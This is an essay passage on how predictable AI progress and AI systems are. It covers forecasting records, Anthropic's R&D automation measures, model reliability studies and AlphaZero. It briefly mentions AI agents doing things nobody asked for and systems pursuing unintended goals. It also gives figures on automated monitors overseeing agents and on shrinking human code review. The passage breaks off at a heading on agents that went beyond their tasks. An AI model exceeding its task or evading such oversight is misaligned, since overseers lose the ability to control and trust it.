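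Vinge expected the future to become unpredictable largely because machines would make progress so fast. In these records, most of the speedup in coding doesn't carry through to the software the public uses. The old trend would have predicted the use of new apps better than the same trend multiplied by the growth in coding. This is only partial evidence against a prediction horizon, because the study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, and download counts can't show whether one of the new programs will turn out to matter a great deal.

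### What "leads" means at Anthropic

At an AI company the product may in turn speed up the engineering, so a delay in reaching the public matters less. In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale by Epoch AI with six levels. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper ones:

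- At AL3, AI collaborates. It can do large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI leads. It can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI works with no person involved, from finding a problem to putting the solution into use.

Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. "Led" is therefore slightly misleading, because a person still gives the instruction and watches what happens, and in ordinary speech we would say that person is leading.

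For the index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models as raters. If these models overestimate Claude's role, 26% is too high. A constant bias would matter less for the rise since February because it would inflate both figures. But part of the rise could still be an illusion if staff began to record more of what their agents did. The index also doesn't measure speed, because a machine could lead a task and finish it no sooner than a person would.

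In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined running time, at a computing cost of about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the question and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Thompson's evolved circuit had similar trouble outside the conditions in which it evolved.

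It is less clear that Claude can judge well what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments from research sessions in which a researcher had chosen a poor next step, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. In a repeat of the test with 127 moments in which the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

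### Has AI development become much faster?

In a September 2026 essay calling on the industry to slow down, Amodei wrote that AI's self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Anthropic's own records allow a partial test of how much faster progress has become.

| Measure | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Lines merged per engineer, spring 2026 | 2024 | 8 times |
| Researchers' estimates of their own output, March 2026 | Working without AI | About 4 times |
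| Pace of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 | Working without AI | Less than 2 times |
| Models' improvement on well-specified tasks, autumn 2026 | A year earlier | About 2 times |

The second figure is the median answer from 130 employees. Cunningham and colleagues used it but doubted it, and the company also expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. The third comes from the company's August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but didn't yet believe that AI had doubled its speed. As in Demirer and colleagues' data, the gain shrinks as the measure gets closer to the final result.

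With Anthropic's permission, METR studied the company's internal data for about 11 weeks, interviewed its staff, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's models appear to have improved as much on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023. METR confidently ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as the reason, and its best guess was that AI caused much of the speed-up.

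This doesn't contradict the August report, because the two make different comparisons. If AI had already made research 1.2 times as fast a year earlier and now makes it 1.9 times as fast, AI would have sped research up by a factor of about 1.6 over that year, and something else would have to explain the rest of the doubling. Anthropic may also have underestimated AI's help in August, or the help may have grown since.

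Among many caveats, METR noted that its own staff disagreed on some points, that earlier progress may have been faster than Anthropic's data suggest, and that the speed-up may be limited to tasks a computer can grade. OpenAI's data lend some support to the last caveat, because in September Ramez Naam read the company's results on its real research tasks as flat.

Amodei was probably right that progress had sped up a good deal at his own company, at least on well-specified work. These records give much less support to his claim about the whole industry. People can also foresee a doubling. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was sceptical of the company's boldest forecasts, but still expected AI to make research engineering at the leading companies perhaps twice as fast by early 2027.

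Outsiders find the pace hard to predict partly because Anthropic removed much of the detail from METR's report. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Even with access to everything, he found it "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

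### Work that fewer people read

People inside these companies may also come to know less about what they are making. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person other than the author fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The pattern is less clear in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the difference disappeared after weighting by contributor.

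So far this hasn't obviously increased failures. He and colleagues found that the company had to undo changes no more often than before. They admit this measure is coarse, and it would miss slow damage such as code becoming harder to maintain. AI review also has benefits. Anthropic found that having Claude check every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

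Much of this code may be understandable, unlike Thompson's circuit, but if nobody has read it, nobody can say how it will behave in cases the tests don't cover. One Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

Agents at Anthropic already do far more than people can follow. In August, about 30,000 were working at any one time on its main internal platform, according to Mint. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked over 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automatic review and passed about 50 of them to a person.

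Anthropic expects some predictions to fail if AI systems begin to build their own successors. The company finds it hard to predict what the economy would look like if human labour stopped being competitive, or what fully automated AI development would mean for most people's daily lives. But it also expects slow processes to limit how quickly life changes for most people, because more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or make an election happen sooner.

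## How well AI and its effects have been forecast

Anthropic's doubts about what it can foresee are one company's opinion. Comparing people's written forecasts with what happened helps show whether they are getting worse at forecasting.

### A test for the prediction horizon

Forecasts usually get worse the further away the event is. Weather forecasts stop being useful about 15 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. If improving machines are bringing a prediction horizon closer, forecasts should turn into guesswork at ever shorter range. Questions that people could once answer usefully three years ahead would become guesswork at two years, and later at one.

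The usual way to mark a forecast is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability *p*, the score is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Researchers average the scores over many questions, and lower is better. Always saying 50% gives exactly 0.25.

The Brier score measures more than calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose it rains on 50 days out of 100. One forecaster says 50% every day. Another says 90% on 50 of the days, 45 of which are rainy, and 10% on the other 50, five of which are rainy. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second 0.09, where lower is better. Forecasters who lost all foresight could therefore stay well calibrated, but their Brier scores would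 get worse.

A low score can also mean that the questions were easy. Someone who always gives 5% to events that happen 5% of the time scores about 0.05 without knowing anything about the individual events. So it is fair to compare scores only between forecasters who answered the same questions.

How far ahead people can predict also depends on their skill. In 2015 the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues compared ordinary forecasters with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. According to the Hindustan Times, superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. If events became harder to predict far ahead while forecasters improved, the added difficulty could go unnoticed.

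### Training loss and what models can do

What people forecast best about AI is training loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. Researchers call the formula for it a scaling law. A common version is

*L* = *E* + *a*/*N*^*α* + *b*/*D*^*β*

where *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters), and *D* is the amount of training data. Researchers estimate the other letters, which are constants, from models they have already trained. *E* is the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became. Training takes computing power roughly in proportion to *N* × *D*. If *α* and *β* are both 0.3, the best use of ten times as much computing power removes about 29% of the loss above *E*, and a hundred times as much removes half of it.

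Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. The law was accurate, but only after they had tried 256 combinations of training settings at each size. With four or 16 combinations, they couldn't find a usable law. They also warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate. In the early 2020s, the two most influential teams in the field disagreed about how quickly to add data as models grew, and developers who followed the first team trained their models on too little data.

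A model's usefulness depends on how well it performs tasks, which is often hard to predict from its loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks that other researchers had used to test models, including quizzes and reading exercises. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them. On the other 28 it was noisy, had no trend, got worse as the loss fell, went up and down, or suddenly jumped. Results for the same task could also differ between studies. Performance on a common-sense quiz followed a clean trend in one study but went up and down in another that offered fewer answer choices. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also describes task performance as hard to extrapolate, even with carefully chosen measures.

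So a forecaster can know how capable the next model will be overall without knowing which tasks it will do well. The models in these studies were weak by today's standards, so they can't have been hard to predict because they were smarter than us. Lourie and colleagues think better methods might make more tasks predictable.

### Test scores a year ahead

METR's task time horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every three months since 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about an hour in February 2025. Doubling every seven months would have brought the best model to 3.3 hours a year later, and doubling every three months would have brought it to 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with a very wide margin of error. Someone who extended the seven-month trend would have guessed too low by a factor of almost four, but could have come much closer by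 noticing that the doubling had sped up.

In one survey, 421 people forecast the best AI scores on five tests at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, which also found a speed-up on several measures of AI ability, helped score the forecasts. The table comes from its *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Test | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
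| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts for a year in which some scores more than doubled. Some forecasters had an advantage because they answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had scored 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. The only large error was on Cybench, where some forecasters hadn't extended the existing trend and others expected companies to keep high scores quiet because a model that is good at hacking would cause alarm.

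Flaws in the benchmark may partly explain the missed forecast on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubted this because it put the share of faulty questions at only 5 to 10%. But OpenAI later audited the benchmark and found that about 16% of all questions had tests that rejected correct solutions, which would make a score of 88% hard to reach honestly.

The people in the survey weren't typical. Most of those with experience in AI had five years of it or less, and half of the whole group expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2030. Those who expected such machines later than 2030 forecast slightly more accurately, but the difference could have been chance.

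### Sixty years of dates for human-level AI

People have been much worse at predicting when AI will match humans. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, discuss a collection of 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date. Leaving out dates after 2100, the predictions had a standard deviation of 26 years and showed no sign of converging. Experts' dates were as scattered as everyone else's. Over a third of all the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years in the future, and the ones that had already failed followed the same pattern. (The middle of Vinge's range, 2005 to 2030, came about 24 years after his essay.)

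Experts do well when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks, and nobody gets that from predicting a single event decades away. Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish insight, meaning new ideas, from grind, meaning steady work known to produce results. People can predict grind quite well, as with the engineering behind Moore's law, but nobody can say when mathematicians will have the insights they need to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 19th-century problem. This distinction fits well with the contrast between predicting training loss and predicting when human-level AI will arrive, since companies can lower the loss by adding computing power and data.

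Expertise can even mislead forecasters. In 1955 four leading researchers proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College that they expected to make significant progress on getting machines to use language or improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues consider this the most reliable-looking forecast of its time, but it was badly wrong. Ten years later Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, correctly predicted that optimism about AI would fade.

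The bad forecasts of AI's arrival were made while computers were far worse than people at engineering, so they are poor evidence that machines are bringing a prediction horizon closer. To meet the test above, forecasts would have to get worse, but these were bad from the beginning.

### Results people thought unlikely

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 for 169 superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity. It asked 172 questions, and the answers to 38 are now known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

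| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, extending trends would have worked poorly if the areas these questions covered had already become unpredictable.

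### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI fully automates coding and then becomes superintelligent, all in 2027. Its co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that detail makes a story less likely to be true but gives people something specific to check. When the group started writing, the scenario's timing was close to the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo.

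The AI Futures Project later graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted speed and that most of the descriptive predictions were on track. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75% or 84%, but almost half of them concern computing power. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

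If progress continued at 65% of the predicted speed, the scenario's path from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expects computing power and staff to grow more slowly, which moves that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By then, Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved to 2029, and Lifland's to the early 2030s. These are large changes for a single year, but the group knew which way to move its dates and roughly how far.

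Forecasts of when AI will automate coding differ partly because people disagree about how useful AI is today. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) presents a simple model based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding, in which uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo puts today's uplift at 2, METR's recent trial with programmers is consistent with a figure as low as 1.04, and Anthropic's staff estimate their own at about 4. Subtracting one from the lowest and highest figures gives 0.04 and 3, which are log₂ 75, or about 6.2, doublings apart. If each doubling took six months, these two figures would lead to dates about three years apart, even if people agreed on everything else.

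### Forecasts of AI's effects on society

The survey of 421 people also asked about a few wider effects of AI. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many people had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, as it had before, but it grew almost fivefold. Forecasters overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

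On three more questions, forecasters estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. They gave 60% for hacking, 65% for acting independently, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. A fourth question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category. Forecasting these ratings, which concern what a model could do, is a different problem from forecasting the harm that people or machines actually cause.

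Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* is one of the few longer-range forecasts to cover social effects. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, calls the essay remarkably accurate. Some events came earlier than Kokotajlo expected, such as AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy, which happened in 2022 rather than 2025. But the surge of AI-written propaganda he predicted did not appear.

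Almost no forecasts of AI's effects on jobs and economic growth can be scored yet. The executives who expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over three years won't know until 2029 whether they were right. The 2022 tournament's questions about the share of people in work or looking for it in rich countries, and about software's share of the American economy, run until 2030. The record on social effects therefore consists mostly of a few answers from a single year, which is too little to show whether such effects are becoming harder to predict.

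### Bias or bad luck?

Forecasting errors that are always in the same direction are easier to fix than errors in both directions. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to each of many events, and 30% of them happen. Their average Brier score is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25, the same as if they had always said 50%. If they say 30% for similar events next time, their score improves to 0.21. So a score no better than chance doesn't prove that events are unpredictable, because the forecaster may have a bias they could correct.

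The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament look biased, though they may have been unlucky. Their probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four AI results would happen if the results were independent, but all four depended on how fast AI improved. If they could only happen together, the chance could be as high as 2.3%.

Forecasting researchers disagree about which explanation is better. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that some of them see one big miss that affected many questions at once, and expect later errors to even out. Others think the usual method fails for AI. Good forecasters normally start from how often similar things have happened in the past and adjust a little, whereas in AI the winners may be people who reason from a big idea such as scaling laws. The post gives a more recent example too. In the summer of 2026 top forecasters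 put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year at only 5%. (These are famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize.)

AI enthusiasts have made the opposite mistake of expecting too much progress. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast that gave a 60% chance of an OpenAI model solving a Millennium Problem in 2025, but no model did. It also lists Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year, and marks it as mostly false. The superforecasters overestimated carbon removal, predicting that by 2024 machines would be taking 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air each year. The actual figure was about 10,000 tonnes.

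The direction of the error therefore depends partly on who is forecasting, and sceptics and enthusiasts could each learn from their own record. This is good evidence of bias, but too few questions have been resolved to say how much of the error correcting for it would remove.

### Machines that forecast

AI systems now make forecasts too. In *ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute's running contest, they answer two kinds of question. Some come from prediction markets, and a program generates the rest from databases of prices and other statistics. Epoch AI explains that the contest reports an index on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. A calculation in *The copier line* shows how it relates to an adjusted Brier score *B*:

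index = 100 × (1 − √*B*)

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Model scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute projected by linear extrapolation that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a likely range from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On that evidence, the projection was accurate to within a few months.

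In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the human forecasts date from 2024, so AI is being compared with an old record. The company has an obvious interest, but the Forecasting Research Institute admits that its method of adjusting for the difference in dates gets less reliable with time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. The human record also includes few market questions. According to *The copier line*, the superforecasters' 57 market questions count for as much as their 521 database questions. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), also from Good Judgment, reported April 2026 scores on market questions of about 0.039 for the superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI.

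Metaculus, a website where people compete at forecasting, compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best bots on the same live questions. A negative score means the bots did worse. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives scores of −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0 for four successive quarters up to the middle of 2025, so the bots did not appear to be catching up. In spring 2026 the score was −1.25, and the difference between the teams was no longer statistically significant. However, nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would overtake the professionals by the middle of 2027.

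On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, for the first time. Jeffrey Liang had built it in under 150 hours, and other AIs came second and fifth. The human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) called similar results earlier in the contest "more like exhibition results", although its author works with a company that builds these systems. He thinks their main advantage is that they can do a week's research in half an hour. One of them read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia.

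### Whose horizon?

If machines become the better forecasters, people working alone may be unable to predict events that a machine still can. Anyone with access to the machine could use its forecasts without following its reasoning, as long as they knew its record on past questions. Alexander Chislenko had already said in 1998 that the point beyond which predictions fail depends on the observer, and machine forecasters make this matter in practice. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one company's AI takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars.

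So machines might help people predict further ahead, contrary to the horizon claim, while also making the world change faster. Which effect is stronger will probably vary by subject. The Metaculus Cup covers only about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, believes people still forecast better than machines over periods of years, but good machine forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly.

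Machine forecasters are also weakest on some of the questions that matter most here. Astral Codex Ten reports that they have underestimated AI progress, just as people have. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that an AI instructed to assume fast progress would only raise all its estimates, without working out what would follow. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI did much worse on conditional questions, which people need answered if they want to steer events. One example is how a new law would change the crime rate.

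### Forecasts nobody can mark yet

None of these records shows a decline in how far ahead people can make useful forecasts, but none tested this properly. A proper test would put similar questions to forecasters of constant skill at several lead times, and repeat this over many years while machines improved. The good one-year forecasts for 2025 are some evidence against a rapid loss of foresight, though mainly about test scores.

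A forecasting record could be perfect right up to a sudden loss of foresight. Suppose foresight fails abruptly in 2032, when machines overtake people at nearly everything. A forecast made in 2026 about 2030 would be as good as ever. One about 2035 would be worthless, but nobody could check it until 2035. Every forecast that people could check before 2032 would look normal. Past records can therefore be evidence against a gradual decline, such as Hanson's fog arriving sooner each year, but they can't rule out a sudden one, such as Vinge's opaque wall.

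Nobody has yet tested whether forecasts made before the arrival of broadly superhuman machines hold up afterward. The next questions in the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If it happens, the tournament's remaining forecasts, some of which run to 2100, will be among the first that people can compare with what happens after artificial general intelligence arrives.

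## Whether people can predict what a particular system will do

Researchers can check a forecast about a single AI system within hours by giving the system a task and watching what it does. They have run many such tests since 2024, and in 2026 companies had to explain several cases in which their systems did things nobody had asked for.

A system may surprise people because it is more skilled than they are and finds a solution they would have missed, because it pursues a goal its developers didn't intend, or because it makes a mistake. Deep Blue surprised Kasparov in 1997 with a very strong move in one game and, apparently, a buggy one in another. The evolved circuits that oscillated at the wrong frequency did exactly what their score rewarded, which was not what their developers intended. The unpredictability Vinge described comes only from greater skill, whereas machines far worse than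 people at a job can still surprise them in the other two ways.

### Easy questions that machines get wrong

In 2024 Lexin Zhou and colleagues studied whether language models had become more reliable as companies made them larger. The larger models answered more questions correctly, but they didn't become reliable on the questions people expected them to get right. We can usually assume that someone who knows calculus can also add, but the researchers found no level of difficulty below which it was safe to trust the models' answers.

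Those models are now old, but later ones had similar trouble. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that after researchers removed the faulty and ambiguous questions from a set of simple tests, almost every model still made mistakes on almost every test. In word puzzles from *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), more than 80% of people found the words "loll" and "illicit", while the models missed each of them about 98% of the time.

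The models did worse than ordinary people, so superhuman skill can't explain these surprises. The word-puzzle failures are also regular enough to predict. Both words contain a doubled consonant, and the models were more like one another than like people in which puzzles were hard for them. Anyone who had seen one model fail on "loll" could have made a fair guess about how the next would do.

Asking a model how hard a question is doesn't help much to predict whether it will answer correctly. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), researchers had models rate the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam without solving them. The models recognised the hardest tasks, but for the rest, their ratings were barely related to whether they succeeded. Adding irrelevant information to a task cut the share of correct answers by about 13 percentage points.

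### Predicting success from a question's demands

A model's average score on a test is also a poor guide to how it will do on any one question. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on it by rating what each question demands. They wrote 18 scales, running from 0 to 5 and above, for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, and how unusual the question is. One scale depends on the time a competent person would need, which is the only measure of difficulty that METR's time horizons use.

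The language model GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks on every scale. The researchers call the result ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". To check the ratings, they had five people rate a sample and agree on a level for each question. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the agreed levels at 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the scale.

The researchers measured a model's ability on one scale by plotting its success rate against the level of that demand, using only questions on which no other demand was higher. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions to the test would lower its average mark but leave its ability score unchanged.

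To predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, people can compare the model's abilities with the question's demands. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the question demands 4. For more exact predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program for each of 15 models to turn a question's demand ratings into a probability of success. On familiar kinds of questions, these programs separated successes from failures about as well as the best alternative methods, and their probabilities were better calibrated. On new kinds of tasks, they did substantially better than the alternatives.

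These results suggest that the models seemed erratic partly because people judged difficulty by what is hard for people. But the method needs a model's results on thousands of questions before it can predict anything about it, and these are short text questions with answers that somebody can mark. An agent that works on a large program for a day faces demands that nobody could list beforehand. Researchers have begun to use the ratings for related purposes. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), for example, uses them to estimate the risk of a wrong answer before the model gives it.

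### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, people can learn to expect it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far this is true by giving models the same question at least 30 times. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is variance's share of the total error. At 0% the model fails in the same way every time, and at 100% its failures have no pattern.

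For example, suppose an agent repeatedly tries to repair a program, and each attempt passes an automated test with probability *p*. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared distance from a perfect result is 1 − *p*. This error is the sum of the squared bias, (1 − *p*)², and the variance, *p*(1 − *p*), so variance's share of it is *p*.

| Chance of passing | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
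|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

An agent whose success rate improves from 50% to 90% becomes easier to predict, because a prediction of success will usually be correct. Yet its error-incoherence also rises from 50% to 90%. High error-incoherence therefore means that a system's remaining failures are hard to anticipate individually, not that the system is unpredictable overall.

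Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science questions, general knowledge, software faults and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the less consistent their errors became. Part of the reason could be that models reason for longer about harder questions. But when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, the long attempts were still much less consistent, even though both groups were right about equally often.

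The effect of ability was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions than smaller ones did. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors were as inconsistent as the smaller models' or more so, though Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. This is weak evidence that more capable models are harder to predict, especially since the largest of these models had only 32 billion parameters.

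They suggest that small variations build up over a long series of steps unless something corrects them, as errors do in the pinball example, but they didn't test this. They did find a partial remedy, which was to average several of o4-mini's answers to a question. The variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. Averaging works for exam questions, but not for actions that an agent can't undo, such as deleting somebody's files.

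*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) gives an example in which the stronger of two models was also the more predictable. On instructions about how many words to write, GPT-5 succeeded 96% of the time, and on 88% of the instructions it also got all ten slightly different versions right. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 83% and 40%. If each version had carried an independent 4% risk of failure, GPT-5 would have got all ten right only about 66% of the time. So its failures seem to cluster on particular instructions, which makes them easier to foresee.

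*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion. Chakrabarti measured how much models disagree with a stronger model, word by word. The share of the squared disagreement due to variation rather than steady bias rose from 31% in models with 1.7 billion parameters to 49% in models with 14 billion. This is a different kind of variance from the one Hägele and colleagues measured, and the preprint has a single author, so it would be worth waiting for a replication.

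Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their experiments can't establish this, because the tasks had clear right answers. They acknowledge that where developers specify the goal badly, the resulting bias might dominate as models improve and other errors disappear.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

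Chess is a better place to study whether more skilled systems surprise people, because chess programs are superhuman. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) asked whether the world's best players could learn ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess without studying human games. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a version of the study in 2025.

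The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for patterns that accompanied particular plans. They kept those that contained information missing from human games and that another AI could learn from examples. For each pattern they kept, or "concept", they collected chess positions in which it mattered.

Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800. Each first tried to find the best move in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same positions, and finally tried new positions that used the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

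| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each saw only 12 or 16 positions at each stage, and the fourth improved by just one position, from 6 out of 16 to 7. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, and the later positions may have been easier, so we can't be sure how much of the gain came from the lessons.

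The players' comments are better evidence that people can understand such play. In one position, AlphaZero's plan was to attack with a bishop, provoke a pawn move and then retreat. The pawn move weakened the defences around the enemy king just enough to justify giving up the queen several moves later. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move but, after seeing the calculations, could explain why AlphaZero's was stronger. The same player found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four positions for that concept, and two of the four in the final test.

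Schut and colleagues failed to teach another concept, which involved giving up a pawn to gain space. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in an early position rejected the right move in a later one. Schut and colleagues think human players may be too attached to rules such as getting the king to safety early.

This supports Hanson's view that people can understand some of the thinking of more capable minds. It also supports Nielsen's point that understanding something doesn't make it predictable, since even after their lessons the grandmasters failed to find AlphaZero's move in 28 of 52 positions. They could still have predicted with great confidence that it would beat them. The study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had thrown out the concepts that another AI couldn't learn.

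### Agents that went beyond their tasks

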